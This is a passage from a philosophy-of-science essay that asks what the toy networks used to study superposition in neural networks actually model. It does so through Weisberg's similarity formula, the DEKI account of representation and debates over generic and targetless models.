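Here r is the maximum rate of growth per individual, and K is the number of individuals that the environment can support. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small and stops when N reaches K. The creators of this logistic model meant it to apply to many real populations, which Elliott-Graves calls general use. They fitted it to the populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut and to fruit flies in a laboratory. Schelling had no real city in mind when he invented his rules for his students. He used them to show how segregation could arise in a city with no particular properties, which Elliott-Graves calls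 generic use.

She thinks Weisberg's "generalised target" fits neither case. If scientists want to learn about many real populations, their model has many particular targets, and "generalised target" is only shorthand for those targets. If they want to explore a possibility, they have no reason to start by collecting what real cases have in common, and Schelling didn't start that way. She thinks a generic target no more exists than a frictionless plane does.

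Elhage and colleagues put the toy network to both generic and general use. The use is generic when they show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They built their data from assumptions rather than deriving the set-up by stripping details from a collection of real networks. The result would still be valuable even if superposition turned out to be rare in practice, just as Schelling's result doesn't depend on how many cities work like his board. Their use becomes general when they guess that superposition probably also occurs in real networks.

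Elliott-Graves warns against inferring that a model's mechanism explains its target because their patterns match, and Philadelphia is her main example. In both Schelling's model and the city, 75% of neighbours are of the same race. But sociologists have identified other causes of segregation in American cities, above all government policies such as redlining. The match can't show which cause produced the segregation, so Schelling's mechanism explains Philadelphia only if somebody rules out the alternatives or shows how much each cause contributed.

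The same gap exists for polysemantic neurons. Both the toy networks and language models contain them, but Lecomte and colleagues show that they can have causes other than superposition. This doesn't make superposition an unlikely explanation, and other evidence supports it. But Elhage and colleagues offer the resemblance as validation, and Elliott-Graves considers that sort of resemblance insufficient.

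A model built for one kind of system sometimes describes many others. Physicists developed the Ising model to study how a magnet loses its magnetism above a critical temperature, but it also describes many other transitions, including the boiling of water. Elliott-Graves attributes this to homogeneity, meaning that the same causes matter in all these systems and their peculiarities make no difference. Ecological populations are less alike. A model of exponential growth applies to every population in the sense that all of them would grow this way if nothing held them back, but it describes few of them well. Bacteria in a laboratory, for example, fit the model only for a while.

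The evidence so far is mixed on whether neural networks are more like magnets or more like populations. Polysemantic neurons occur in both image classifiers and language models, which suggests a common cause. But the details of superposition vary with the activation function and the correlations between features. The existence of superposition in the toy network is therefore more likely to generalize to other networks than its shape is.

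Testing more toy networks can't settle this, because such tests show that a result holds across many possible systems. Weisberg and John Matthewson distinguish this from holding across many actual ones. A result that appears under too many conditions can even be suspicious. In some variants of Schelling's model, the board becomes segregated even though the households prefer neighbours unlike themselves. Elliott-Graves takes this as a sign that something in the set-up may be producing the segregation.

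### The network without interference

The imagined larger network, which has a separate neuron for every feature, looks like a case of hypothetical modelling. Which of Weisberg's two varieties it belongs to depends on the number of features. If a task has a million features, somebody could in principle build a network with a million suitable neurons, and it just happens not to exist. If the number of features is infinite, as Elhage and colleagues often picture it, nobody could build a network with enough neurons.

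However, a model can depict one thing and be about another. Verreault-Julien (2022), in *Representing Non-actual Targets?*, gives the example of *Animal Farm*, which depicts a farm run by pigs but is about Soviet communism. He argues that philosophers have often mistaken what a model depicts for its target, which is whatever we use the model to reason about. In physics lectures, Richard Feynman described a machine made of a ratchet and a pawl that would turn forever if the laws of thermodynamics failed. He used it to explain why the work that real heat engines can do is limited, and patent examiners use the same reasoning to reject real designs. Verreault-Julien therefore considers the machine a model of an actual target, whereas Weisberg counts it as a model of an impossible one.

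His case from economics is closer to the toy network. Economists have proved that a whole economy can be in equilibrium under certain conditions. No real economy meets these conditions, but economists use the ideal economy as a benchmark for measuring how inefficient real markets are. A larger network without interference could be the same kind of benchmark. The researchers measure how much of its activity the smaller network can recover, and the result is a fact about the smaller network.

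On this view, the imagined network is part of the interpretation of the input and isn't the target. Weisberg's terms make this slightly awkward, because he defines an assignment as a mapping between the model and a real or imagined target. If x is assigned to the larger network, that network seems to be a target by definition. Still, Verreault-Julien's reading fits the research better. Nobody runs these experiments to learn how a network without interference behaves, because the researchers stipulated that behaviour when they generated the data.

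Questions that seem to be about the imagined network may still be about an actual one. A researcher might ask how many neurons Claude 3 Sonnet would need to be free of interference, but the answer depends on how many features Claude 3 Sonnet actually encodes. Verreault-Julien similarly argues that a model of his coffee mug in pieces is about the actual mug, because the actual mug is breakable.

Philosophers who accept non-actual targets have to explain what these are. Weisberg first says that the targets of hypothetical models are "nothing at all", then refines this to say they are possibilities, but he defers the metaphysics of possibilities. Mauricio Suárez holds that a model can have a fictional target, and that what matters is whether scientists follow good rules when they draw inferences from the model. Verreault-Julien objects that both answers commit us to puzzling objects. We can't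 observe a possibility or a fiction, so it is unclear how we could discover that a claim about one is false. Other philosophers, including Nguyen and Frigg, hold that a model must denote something to represent a target, and that it can't denote what doesn't exist. Verreault-Julien thinks this avoids the puzzling objects but makes it hard to see how scientists learn anything from models without actual targets.

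Cassini rejects the premise that some models lack a target, because he thinks modellers construct targets. On his view, a model of three-sex organisms has those organisms as its target whether or not any exist. Models differ in their domain of application, the range of real phenomena to which we can successfully apply them. He adds that this range is always provisional, since a species with three sexes might exist on some distant planet.

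For the toy network, this proposal only moves the difficulty. If Elhage and colleagues' target is "networks with sparse features", then the target exists because they have constructed it. But it is still doubtful whether any language model lies within the domain of application, which again raises the question of where the boundary of the class lies. One advantage of Cassini's terms is that if no language model turned out to have sparse features, he could say that the toy network had lost a hoped-for application without having to decide whether it had ever represented anything.

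### Pentagons for their own sake

The study of geometry is the best candidate for targetless modelling, because Elhage and colleagues could investigate the regular shapes without asking whether a language model's features form a tetrahedron.

The Game of Life has a similar history. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Weisberg quotes, observed that people start by describing cells and rules but soon talk about "gliders", patterns that seem to travel across the grid although no cell moves. Similarly, the toy network's matrix W contains only numbers, but researchers soon began to talk about pentagons that form and stretch. Weisberg thinks such exercises can train scientists to notice things in real targets they would otherwise miss. Someone who has seen an antipodal pair in a toy network knows to look for features in opposite directions elsewhere.

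Elhage and colleagues found the shapes while pursuing a question about larger networks, though. Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, compare this kind of drift to abstract art. Philosophers of science usually take abstraction to mean leaving out details while keeping the same target, as when a physicist ignores the colour of a pendulum. Stuart and Kozlov call this subtractive abstraction. In generative abstraction, the maker leaves the original subject behind and explores the new object's own features. Mondrian's paintings of trees became steadily more abstract, and abstract painters eventually produced works whose lines and colours no longer depict anything visible.

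The difference affects how we can use a model to justify a claim. A model made by subtractive abstraction retains true information about its target, so we can trust it about the parts that remain. We can also put the missing details back. Nobody made the toy network by removing parts of a language model, so there are no missing details to restore, and any confidence that the pentagons resemble something in a language model has to come from other evidence.

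Stuart and Kozlov also hold that the product of generative abstraction usually represents something new. Kandinsky and Mondrian insisted that their paintings were about something, such as feeling or harmony. The geometry of the toy network might likewise be about a mathematical problem, that of how a system with limited room should arrange directions that interfere with one another. This is plausible because several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem about charges on a sphere. If so, "targetless" would be the wrong word, although the target would still not be a language model.

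A model can also acquire a target later. Cassini quotes Frigg and Nguyen on Paul Dirac's model of the electron, which implied particles with the wrong charge that nobody had seen and that turned out to be positrons. If researchers found pentagons of features in a language model, they could reasonably start using the toy network's geometry as a model of that language model without changing any number in W.

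### One network, several uses

The toy network may belong to more than one kind. Elliott-Graves, who distinguishes general from generic models, writes that no model is either in itself and that these words describe what somebody does with it. The same seems true of Weisberg's four kinds, since they depend on a construal and different people can construe the same equations differently. On this view, the toy network is generic in the demonstration of superposition, general in the guess about real networks and possibly targetless in the study of pentagons. If somebody fits it to one layer of one language model, it will be target-directed as well.

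Cassini would count differently, because he makes the target part of what identifies a model, so a new target gives a new model. On his view, Henighan and colleagues created a second model with the same equations when they used them to represent a network that memorises its training examples. The choice between these ways of counting matters little, because on either view we have to know how somebody is using the equations to tell what they are about.

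This removes the apparent conflict between the candidate targets and answers some bad objections. Finding a transformer without superposition wouldn't refute the demonstration that superposition is possible, and a study of pentagons isn't defective just because language models may not have any.

*Toy Models of Superposition* does not say which of these uses a particular claim depends on. Weisberg observes that scientists often leave unstated what the parts of a model stand for, because their colleagues share conventions for reading it. Such conventions seem weak here, since the paper uses x for both the true features of a task and the activations of an imagined network. A reader of the sentence "features form antipodal pairs" may not know whether it describes the toy models, every network with sparse features, or Claude.

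Being free to change a model's use doesn't make every use a good one. A researcher can declare a language model to be the toy model's target in a single sentence, just as Weisberg could declare Philadelphia to be the target of Schelling's board. Weisberg and Elliott-Graves agree that the board and the city both show 75%, but disagree about how much that resemblance matters.

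## What would make the toy network similar to a language model?

The toy network and a language model both learn their weights from data, and both may encode more features than they have dimensions. Whether these similarities make one a model of the other depends on which of Nguyen and Frigg's questions they are meant to answer. Similarity is a poor answer to the Semantic Question but a much better answer to the Accuracy Question, and Weisberg has expressed it as a formula.

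### Why resemblance alone is not enough

Nguyen and Frigg give several reasons to reject the view that a model represents its target if and only if the two resemble each other. Resemblance is symmetric, so if the toy network resembles Claude, then Claude resembles the toy network and would have to be a model of it. Resemblance is also reflexive (everything resembles itself), so every network would represent itself.

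Resemblance is also too common to be enough for representation. A mug and a dog resemble each other if both are in East London. Structural resemblance, which concerns only how parts are related, is no rarer. Five people at a round table have the same pattern of neighbours as five features in a pentagon. Philosophers call such an exact match an isomorphism, but the people don't represent the features.

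The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and Putnam concluded that the trail doesn't represent him. Similarly, an engineer might train a small network to compress weather station readings and happen to end up with the same weights as a toy network. This would not make the engineer's network a model of a language model.

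The worst problem is that a model could never be wrong. If the toy network had to share a property with a language model to represent the language model as having it, it could represent the language model's features as forming pentagons only if they did. If they turned out not to, the toy network wouldn't be wrong, because it would never have represented them as forming pentagons.

We can exclude the mug and the dog by counting only relevant resemblances, but somebody has to decide what is relevant. *Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg, 2012) repeats Nelson Goodman's example of asking which two of a green square, a red square and a red circle are most alike. There is no obvious answer, nor is there one for the toy network, the image classifier InceptionV1 and a transformer's residual stream. The toy network and InceptionV1 both use a ReLU, InceptionV1 and the transformer both have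 many layers, and the toy network and the residual stream both lack preferred axes.

### Somebody has to propose the resemblance

Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, keeps resemblance in his account of representation but adds the person who uses the model. His formula is "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or group of scientists, X is a model and W is some aspect of the world. The scientist claims that certain properties of the model are similar, to some degree, to properties of the target, and Giere calls this claim a theoretical hypothesis. For example, James Watson claimed that DNA had the structure of his tin and cardboard model, not that it was made of the same materials. The angles in his model differed slightly from those between real chemical bonds, but they were close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix.

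Nguyen and Frigg point out that this gives their two questions separate answers. The model represents its target because of the proposal, which answers the Semantic Question. The answer to the Accuracy Question depends on whether the proposed resemblance exists. A model can therefore be wrong, because a proposal can be false, and the ant's trail doesn't represent Churchill, because nobody proposed that it did. Symmetry is harder to avoid, since anyone who proposes that the toy network is like a language model seems to accept that the language model is like the toy network.

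The purpose matters because scientists may need several models of the same target. Giere's example is water, which physicists treat as a continuous fluid when studying its flow through pipes and as a collection of molecules when studying Brownian motion. The basic toy network and its variants with a ReLU on the hidden layer can likewise model the same target for different purposes.

To apply Giere's view, we have to write out the hypotheses that a user of the toy network might be proposing:

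- The toy network is similar to the residual stream of a trained transformer in that both encode more features than they have dimensions.
- The toy network is similar to that residual stream in that the dimensionalities of their features cluster at the same few fractions.

Elhage and colleagues come close to proposing that language models resemble the toy network in using superposition, but they omit something Giere requires. They say how confident they are that superposition carries over, but not how close the resemblance should be. A language model with 1% more features than dimensions would satisfy the hypothesis as well as one with a hundred times as many features as dimensions, although listing every feature would be a very different problem in each.

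Toon (2012) agrees with Giere that bringing in scientists is a promising way to defend the similarity view, but argues that Giere's account does not capture what scientists do when they use a model. Nguyen and Frigg think proposed resemblance covers many cases but not all, because people translate the results of some models by rules other than resemblance.

### Weisberg's formula

Giere thinks scientists don't need an objective measure of similarity. Weisberg wants one, partly because critics such as Goodman and W. V. O. Quine dismissed similarity as a notion that nobody had properly analysed. He also wants scientists who disagree about a model to be able to find out where they disagree.

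He starts from *Features of Similarity* (1977), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky treats an object as a collection of features and judges similarity by comparing the collections. Shared features make two objects more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar. This can make similarity asymmetric. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea, which would be impossible if similarity were a distance between two points.

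Weisberg also calls traits "features", but "trait" is clearer here because a network encodes features of a different kind. He sorts traits into attributes, which are states and patterns, and mechanisms, which are the rules that produce them. The clusters on Schelling's board are an attribute, and the rule by which unhappy households move is a mechanism. In the toy network, a pentagon is an attribute and the ReLU is part of a mechanism.

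The full formula is:

Similarity = [θf(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ)] / [θf(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ) + αf(Mₐ − Tₐ) + βf(Mₘ − Tₘ) + γf(Tₐ − Mₐ) + δf(Tₘ − Mₘ)]

M stands for the model's traits and T for the target's, with a subscript a for attributes and m for mechanisms. The symbol ∩ denotes the traits that both have, and the minus sign denotes those that the left-hand side has and the right-hand side lacks. The function f gives the importance of each trait, and the six Greek letters set how much each group of traits counts. The result ranges from 0, when the model and target share none of the listed traits, to 1, when they share all of them.

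Weisberg assumes that the importance of two traits together is the sum of their separate weights. Without this assumption, a modeller with ten traits might have to assign 1,024 weights, one for every combination, and he doubts that scientists could do anything like this. In the simplest version, every weight is 1, and the formula becomes the number of shared traits divided by the number of traits that at least one side has.

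It is not entirely clear which of Nguyen and Frigg's questions the formula answers. In his reply to critics, Weisberg says that models represent their targets because they share important features with them. Taken literally, this would again make it impossible for a model to be wrong about everything on the list, since a model with a score of 0 would not represent its target at all. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg uses the formula more cautiously. He puts the score into a hypothesis like Giere's, which says that a model is similar to its target to a certain degree for a certain purpose, and asks what evidence would confirm it. This use fits the Accuracy Question, and the formula works best as an answer to that question.

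### Ten traits and two targets

Nobody seems to have calculated such a score for the toy network. The traits, verdicts and weights below are illustrative, so the scores only show how the formula behaves.

The toy model has two targets, the residual stream of a trained transformer and the class of small ReLU autoencoders that learn from very sparse data. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and those in this class compress the input into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it with a ReLU. They may use one matrix for both steps or a different matrix for each, and their features may be independent or correlated. The class has a trait only if all its members have it.

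| Trait | Kind | Toy network | Transformer's residual stream | Small ReLU autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature directions are not all perpendicular | Attribute | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Dimensionalities cluster at fixed fractions | Attribute | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Each feature is rarely active | Attribute | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Features are independent of one another | Attribute | Yes | No | No |
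| The design gives the hidden vector no preferred axes | Attribute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A nonlinear step removes small false readings | Mechanism | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| One matrix both compresses and expands | Mechanism | Yes | No | No |
| Training rewards reproducing the input | Mechanism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Many layers work in sequence | Mechanism | No | Yes | No |
| Attention moves information between positions | Mechanism | No | Yes | No |

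A language model's features are hardly independent, since a text that mentions a plaintiff is more likely to mention a judge. Language models also usually learn to predict the next token rather than reproduce their input. A verdict of "unknown" means that we would need to know the true features, or how the transformer uses them, to check the trait. One answer may still be more likely than the other. For example, Elhage and colleagues' point about people with only a modest public presence makes it quite plausible that many features are rarely active.

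The transformer definitely shares only one trait with the toy network, the lack of preferred axes. Whether it has four others is unknown, so its score could be anywhere from 1/10 to 5/10. For somebody already convinced that the transformer's features are rarely active and not all perpendicular, the range narrows to between 3/10 and 5/10.

The score for the autoencoders excludes depth and attention because neither they nor the toy network have them. Five of the remaining eight traits are definitely shared and one is unknown, so the score is between 5/8 and 6/8, or about 0.63 to 0.75. The toy network belongs to the class and so has every trait that all the members have, which means it loses points only for traits that the class as a whole lacks.

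The two ranges also differ in how easily researchers could narrow them. Elhage and colleagues found the clustering in networks whose features were independent and equally important. Researchers could test whether it occurs throughout the class by training more small networks on other kinds of data, which takes little compute, but they can't settle the transformer's four unknown traits that way.

The scores also depend on the list. Adding "learns by gradient descent", the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, would raise the transformer's lowest score from 0.1 to 0.18 (2/11), although nobody would have learnt anything new. Adding "learns to predict the next token" would instead lower it to 0.09 (1/11), and would penalise the toy network twice for the same difference in training. Weisberg leaves the list to the context and a field's existing practice rather than to a general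 rule, and expects it to change as scientists learn more. A score of 0.5 therefore means little by itself, and we can fairly compare two scores only if they come from the same list.

### The same networks with different weights

Weisberg chooses the weights to suit the purpose of the modelling. Someone who wants an extremely accurate model counts everything. Someone who only asks how a pattern could possibly arise ignores mechanisms altogether. Someone who builds a minimal model wants to isolate one or a few main causes, and so doesn't penalise the model for what it leaves out. Applied to the ten traits, these choices and two others give the following illustrative scores:

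| What counts | Transformer's residual stream | Small ReLU autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, equally | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Everything, but non-perpendicular directions count five times | 0.07 to 0.64 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| Everything except what the toy network leaves out | 0.13 to 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Attributes only | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Mechanisms only | 0 to 0.20 | 0.67 |

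The toy network may fit the transformer as well as it fits the autoencoders if we compare only attributes, but it fits the transformer badly if we compare only mechanisms, even on the most generous assumptions. Two researchers could agree on every verdict and still disagree about whether the toy network is a good model of a transformer, because one cares about the pattern and the other about what produces it. The formula makes this kind of disagreement visible, as Weisberg intended.

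Giving extra weight to non-perpendicular directions widens the transformer's range from 0.4 to 0.57, because this is one of the traits that nobody can yet check. The extra weight might still seem natural, since most people want the toy network for studying superposition.

The attributes-only scores use a formula from Weisberg's reply to critics, which divides the shared attributes by the shared attributes plus those that only the model has. This is slightly odd, because he says the aim is to reproduce the target's attributes, so we might expect a penalty for the attributes the model misses. If that penalty replaced the one for extra attributes, the toy network would score a perfect 1 for the transformer however the unknown traits turned out, because the list contains no attribute that the transformer has and the toy network lacks.

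For minimal models, Weisberg also requires that at least one of the shared mechanisms be a main cause of what happens in the target, however high the similarity score. The only mechanism on the list that the toy network could share with the transformer is the removal of small false readings. If the transformer has no such mechanism, the toy network is not a good minimal model of it, even if they share all the attributes in doubt. The small autoencoders meet the condition because their superposition depends on the ReLU.

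The weights can also make similarity asymmetric, as in Tversky's experiment, although everything is still perfectly similar to itself. If we treat the transformer as a model of the toy network and again ignore whatever the model leaves out, the score is between 0.33 and 0.71, compared with 0.13 to 0.63 when the toy network is the model of the transformer.

In some sciences, modellers can use theory to choose the weights. Fluid mechanics, for example, shows which properties matter most in a model of the atmosphere. Where there is no such theory, Weisberg thinks the choice is partly empirical, and modellers may have to work with the model to find out which mechanisms matter. Interpretability seems to be in this position. Elhage and colleagues learnt how much the ReLU matters by training a network without one.

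### How close is close enough?

The formula assumes that a trait is either shared or not, but many traits are quantities that match only roughly. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker illustrates this problem with the model of San Francisco Bay in *Getting (even more) serious about similarity* (2015). The model's Froude number, one of the numbers that describe how water flows, was close to the real bay's but not equal to it. Parker finds it more natural to say that the two numbers are similar than that the model and the bay share a trait.

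Weisberg replies that a trait can be a range. If the bay's Froude number is exactly 1, we can count the model as sharing the trait as long as its own number is between 0.9 and 1.1. He sees nothing strange in building a similarity that comes in degrees from traits that are either shared or not. Doing so analyzes similarity in simpler terms, as Quine and Goodman demanded.

The reply works only if somebody can choose the range. The toy network's dimensionalities cluster at five fractions between 0.375 and 0.75. If we allow a margin of 0.05 on either side of each fraction, the five ranges cover about 86% of the values between 0.325 and 0.8, so most features would pass even if they were scattered evenly over that interval. A margin of 0.01 covers only about 21% of the interval, but it might exclude a language model whose pentagons are slightly distorted, as they are in the trained toy networks.

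Khosrowi develops this objection in *Getting Serious about Shared Features* (2018). To say that a model and its target share a trait could mean that their traits are identical, close enough, or similar enough. Identity is too strict, because successful models rarely match their targets exactly. Closeness makes sense only for quantities. And if "shared" means "similar enough", Weisberg's account of similarity is circular.

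Khosrowi accepts that we can sometimes use theory to work out how closely a model must resemble its target. Engineers who test a small aeroplane in a wind tunnel may know how precisely its shape has to match the real one. But economists who model financial markets have no theory for working out how accurately they must set the speed at which traders learn. To know that, they would need much of the understanding that they hope to get from the model. We also can't call a trait shared just because it makes the model successful, since sharing traits was supposed to explain the success.

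The toy network is more like the market models than the aeroplane. We have no theory of how close to 2/5 the dimensionalities of a language model's features must be for reasoning about pentagons to be useful. Khosrowi adds that Weisberg himself wanted the formula to reflect judgments that scientists can make, rather than depend on hidden features of models and targets. Four of the ten traits are currently hidden for the transformer.

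Khosrowi would keep the formula but let "shared" mean different things for different traits. On our list, it would mean "identical" for attention, since a network either has attention or lacks it, and "close" for clustering. For the removal of false readings, it would mean "similar", because a smoother activation function might do roughly what a ReLU does. This seems right and would make the table more accurate, but Khosrowi admits that it doesn't supply the missing thresholds.

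Parker also objects to weighting traits separately, because errors can compensate for each other. A model might underestimate one quantity, overestimate another and still predict a third correctly. Weisberg answers that the modeller should then put the weight on the third quantity, or combine traits that belong together. Two traits on the list, sparse features and the removal of small false readings, do seem to belong together, because the removal helps the toy network only if its features are rarely active, as the pentagon showed. If they were weighted separately, a transformer with an equivalent of the ReLU but without sparse features would gain a point for a mechanism that does little for it.

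### Better and worse versions, but of what?

The formula is more useful for comparing several models of the same target. Weisberg's main example in *Validating Idealized Models* is a pair of models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. Both divide the forest into a grid of cells that change from one stage of growth to another, and both produce the patchy pattern that ecologists wanted to explain. One model is flat, while the other, called BEFORE, has four layers of vegetation in each cell, so it can represent a closed canopy and storms that knock down the tallest trees. An ecologist can say which extra traits BEFORE shares with a forest without knowing how similar either model is to a forest overall.

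We can compare versions of the toy network in the same way. Henighan and colleagues thought that using separate matrices to compress and expand the input would be more faithful to most real networks. In a version that does this, "one matrix both compresses and expands" drops out of the transformer's calculation, and the equally weighted score rises from between 1/10 and 5/10 to between 1/9 and 5/9. If the features are also correlated, it rises to between 1/8 and 5/8. The new version scores higher whichever of the four unknown traits the transformer has, as long as the new version's behaviour on the other traits stays the same. So researchers can make the toy network more similar to a transformer without knowing how similar it is. But a higher score doesn't always make a version more useful, and Henighan and colleagues had reasons to keep the single matrix.

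For Weisberg, the target determines which traits to compare, so we have to choose it first, and we can't use his formula to check whether we chose the right one. The toy network is more similar to small autoencoders than to a transformer on almost every set of weights above, but this is no evidence that Elhage and colleagues were modelling autoencoders. The shipbuilder's small hull is more like another small hull than like an ocean liner, and the shipbuilder still uses it to learn about the liner. If the highest score decided what a model was about, the toy network would always be a model of itself, because nothing else is sure to score 1.

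## What does the toy network represent on the DEKI account?

The shipbuilder's small hull is about the liner because of how the shipbuilder uses it. Nguyen and Frigg explain what such use involves in their DEKI account, named after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. The account builds on ideas that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin developed partly to explain pictures. Nobody seems to have applied it to the toy network in print, so the application below is an interpretation.

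### Water that stands for money

Around 1950, the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built a machine that pumps water through pipes, valves and tanks, and other economists used it as a model of an economy. The central bank of Guatemala bought one. How the bank used it is not public, but in *The Turn of the Valve*, Frigg and Nguyen (2017) imagine the bank's economists using it in 1953, after the chewing gum company Wrigley's announced that it would stop buying Guatemalan gum. The economists close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" falls, the water in a tank marked "surplus balances" rises, and a graph marked "interest rates" goes down.

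The machine is a model of an economy because Phillips interpreted its parts that way, not because it looks like one. When he described an early version, he counted one cubic inch of water as a hundred tons of a commodity. If someone else interpreted the tanks as schools and universities and the water as students moving between them, the same machine would be a model of an education system.

Nguyen and Frigg therefore define a model as a pair, M = (X, I), where X is an object and I is an interpretation that matches each relevant property of X with one property from some subject Z. For the machine, X is plumbing and Z is economics. *The Turn of the Valve* adds two rules. The interpretation must match all-or-nothing properties (such as being a tank) with all-or-nothing properties, and quantities with quantities. For each matched pair of quantities, it must also specify which values correspond,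 as Phillips did with his cubic inch.

X and Z can be the same kind of thing. The small hull already has a bow, so the shipbuilder's interpretation matches its bow with a ship's bow.

People can choose any interpretation of a model, but that choice then determines what the model's results represent. Suppose economists let a tank stand for money held abroad and one litre stand for a trillion pounds. If the tank ends up with three litres in it, the model economy has three trillion pounds abroad, even if the economists wanted a different result.

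### Portraying something and denoting it

This definition of a model deliberately doesn't mention a target, because some models have none. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell made a model of the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. There is no ether, so his model can't be a representation of the ether, but it isn't a model of nothing in particular either. Nguyen and Frigg, following Goodman, call it an ether-representation.

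A Z-representation portrays a Z, and any object becomes one if somebody interprets it in terms of Z. A representation of a Z denotes a Z, meaning that it refers to one as a name refers to its bearer, so the Z must exist. Niels Bohr's model of hydrogen both portrays and denotes hydrogen. A verbal description of the Higgs boson denotes the particle without portraying it. A model can also portray one thing and denote another. The Chicago police have used models of epidemics to study crime, so these models are epidemic-representations and representations of crime.

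A model M = (X, I) represents a target T if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. M denotes T. (Parts of M may also denote parts of T.)
2. M exemplifies some properties from the subject Z. Roughly, it displays them, as a sample does.
3. M comes with a key, a rule that turns these properties into properties that somebody could ascribe to T.
4. M imputes at least one of the resulting properties to T.

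The fourth condition is shorthand, because the user, not the model, ascribes the property. If the target lacks the property, the model misrepresents the target. The similarity view seemed to imply that a language model is also a model of the toy network. The DEKI account avoids this because denotation runs in only one direction.

### Interpreting random numbers

For the toy network, X has to include more than the weights. The matrix W is a table of numbers, and nothing in a table is rarely active. Sparsity comes from the program that generates the inputs, so X is the trained network together with that program. (X doesn't have to be a physical object, so we can think of the network as a mathematical function or as something that runs on a chip.)

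The interpretation then looks roughly like this, if Z is language models:

| Property of the toy network | What it stands for | Source of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate xᵢ is not zero | A feature is present, e.g. a token refers to a certain famous person | Stipulation |
| Sparsity S | How rarely this happens in text | Stipulation |
| Importance Iᵢ | How much the feature could improve predictions | Stipulation |
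| Hidden vector h | The activity of one layer | Identity, except that h is much smaller |
| Wᵢ and Wⱼ are not perpendicular | Two features interfere | Identity |
| The final ReLU | A nonlinear step in a later layer | Partly identity |

The lower half of the table works like the small hull, because the toy network is itself a neural network. Its hidden vector already is the activity of a layer, so nobody needs to declare it one. The upper half works like the hydraulic machine, because a random number has no more to do with a famous person than water has to do with money. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a coordinate might stand for a famous person in a language model, or for a floppy-ear detector in an image classifier. We can swap one for the other without changing any weights, just as we can take the hydraulic machine to represent a school system instead of an economy.

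The famous person is a problem, though, because under Frigg and Nguyen's rules an interpretation can't match a quantity with an all-or-nothing property. A token either refers to Martin Luther King or it doesn't, but xᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1.

We could fix this by matching only the fact that xᵢ is not zero with the reference to King, as the table does. But then the difference between 0.2 and 0.9 means nothing, even though training penalises the network for getting it wrong. Alternatively, we could match xᵢ with the strength of a neuron's response to King in the imagined larger network. This fits the rules better and gives the imagined network a role, because that network turns a yes-or-no fact about a text into a quantity. It is also one of the two meanings that Elhage and colleagues give x, but they don't specify how strong a response 0.9 stands for, so we still lack a scale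 like Phillips's hundred tons.

On DEKI, a model is an object paired with an interpretation, so these two readings of x give two models that share one object. Changing the target doesn't necessarily make a new model, though Cassini would count a new one whenever the target changes.

### What the toy network is a sample of

A royal blue swatch in a paint shop exemplifies royal blue because it has that colour and also refers to it. The swatch is also rectangular and weighs ten grams, but in the shop it doesn't refer to those properties. In a geometry class, the same swatch might exemplify being rectangular. So the context has to make a property relevant. People also have to be able to detect the property, so a swatch that is too small to see doesn't exemplify any colour.

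A hydraulic machine can't exemplify an interest rate in this sense, because it doesn't have one. Frigg and Nguyen solve this by letting a model have properties under an interpretation. The machine has a falling interest rate under Phillips's interpretation if it has the hydraulic property he matched with one. They suggest treating claims about such properties like claims about fiction. It is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, though it is not literally true.

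Take the pentagon, with its five features in two dimensions, and let each feature stand for a token's reference to one of five famous people. The toy network then has some of its properties literally and others only under the interpretation:

| Literally | Under the interpretation |
|---|---|
| It encodes five coordinates in two dimensions | A layer encodes five people in two dimensions |
| When x₁ = 1 and the rest are 0, two other outputs are about 0.31 | When a token refers to the first person, a later layer also gets a faint signal for two others |
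| At S = 0.95, about 23% of inputs have at least one active coordinate | About 23% of tokens refer to at least one of the five people |
| About 2% of inputs have several active coordinates | About 2% of tokens refer to several of them at once |

Unlike any ordinary text, the text in the last two rows would mention the same five people almost constantly, and some of its words would refer to two of them at once. This is harmless, because researchers who study the pentagon don't select those properties as relevant, so the network doesn't exemplify them, even though it has them under the interpretation. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of features of which only one can be active at a time, which would suit famous people better. Those networks tended to encode such features in opposite directions.

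Many literal properties don't matter either. The hydraulic machine needs a motor and gravity to keep the water moving, but neither corresponds to anything in the economy. Similarly, the individual entries of W in the basic toy network don't matter, because the hidden layer has no preferred axes, so researchers usually look at WᵀW instead.

In two dimensions, training often got stuck in an arrangement that was not the best one, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. For some small networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, they trained a thousand and showed the best. Training produced the failures just as it produced the pentagons, but the researchers didn't treat the failures as evidence about the best geometry. When they plotted the failures as well, they saw that each shape had its own loss curve, which made the failures informative.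 Similarly, the hydraulic machine often leaked water onto the floor, which economists first saw as a technical fault and later interpreted as money flowing into the black economy.

A toy network is useful because a property must be detectable to be exemplified. A language model may well contain superposition, but so far only the toy network can exemplify it, because we don't know the language model's features. Even in a toy network, detecting a property can take some work. Nobody could spot a tetrahedron by reading the 12,000 weights of a network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. The shapes became visible only after the researchers calculated each feature's dimensionality.

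Whether a property is literal or interpreted also affects what a model can be used to prove. The toy network can be used to prove that superposition is possible because it literally has superposition, with the coordinates themselves as its features. The proof doesn't depend on interpreting a coordinate as something else, such as a famous person. A hydraulic machine, by contrast, can't be used to show that falling exports can lower interest rates, because it has no interest rates.

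### A network, a type or nothing

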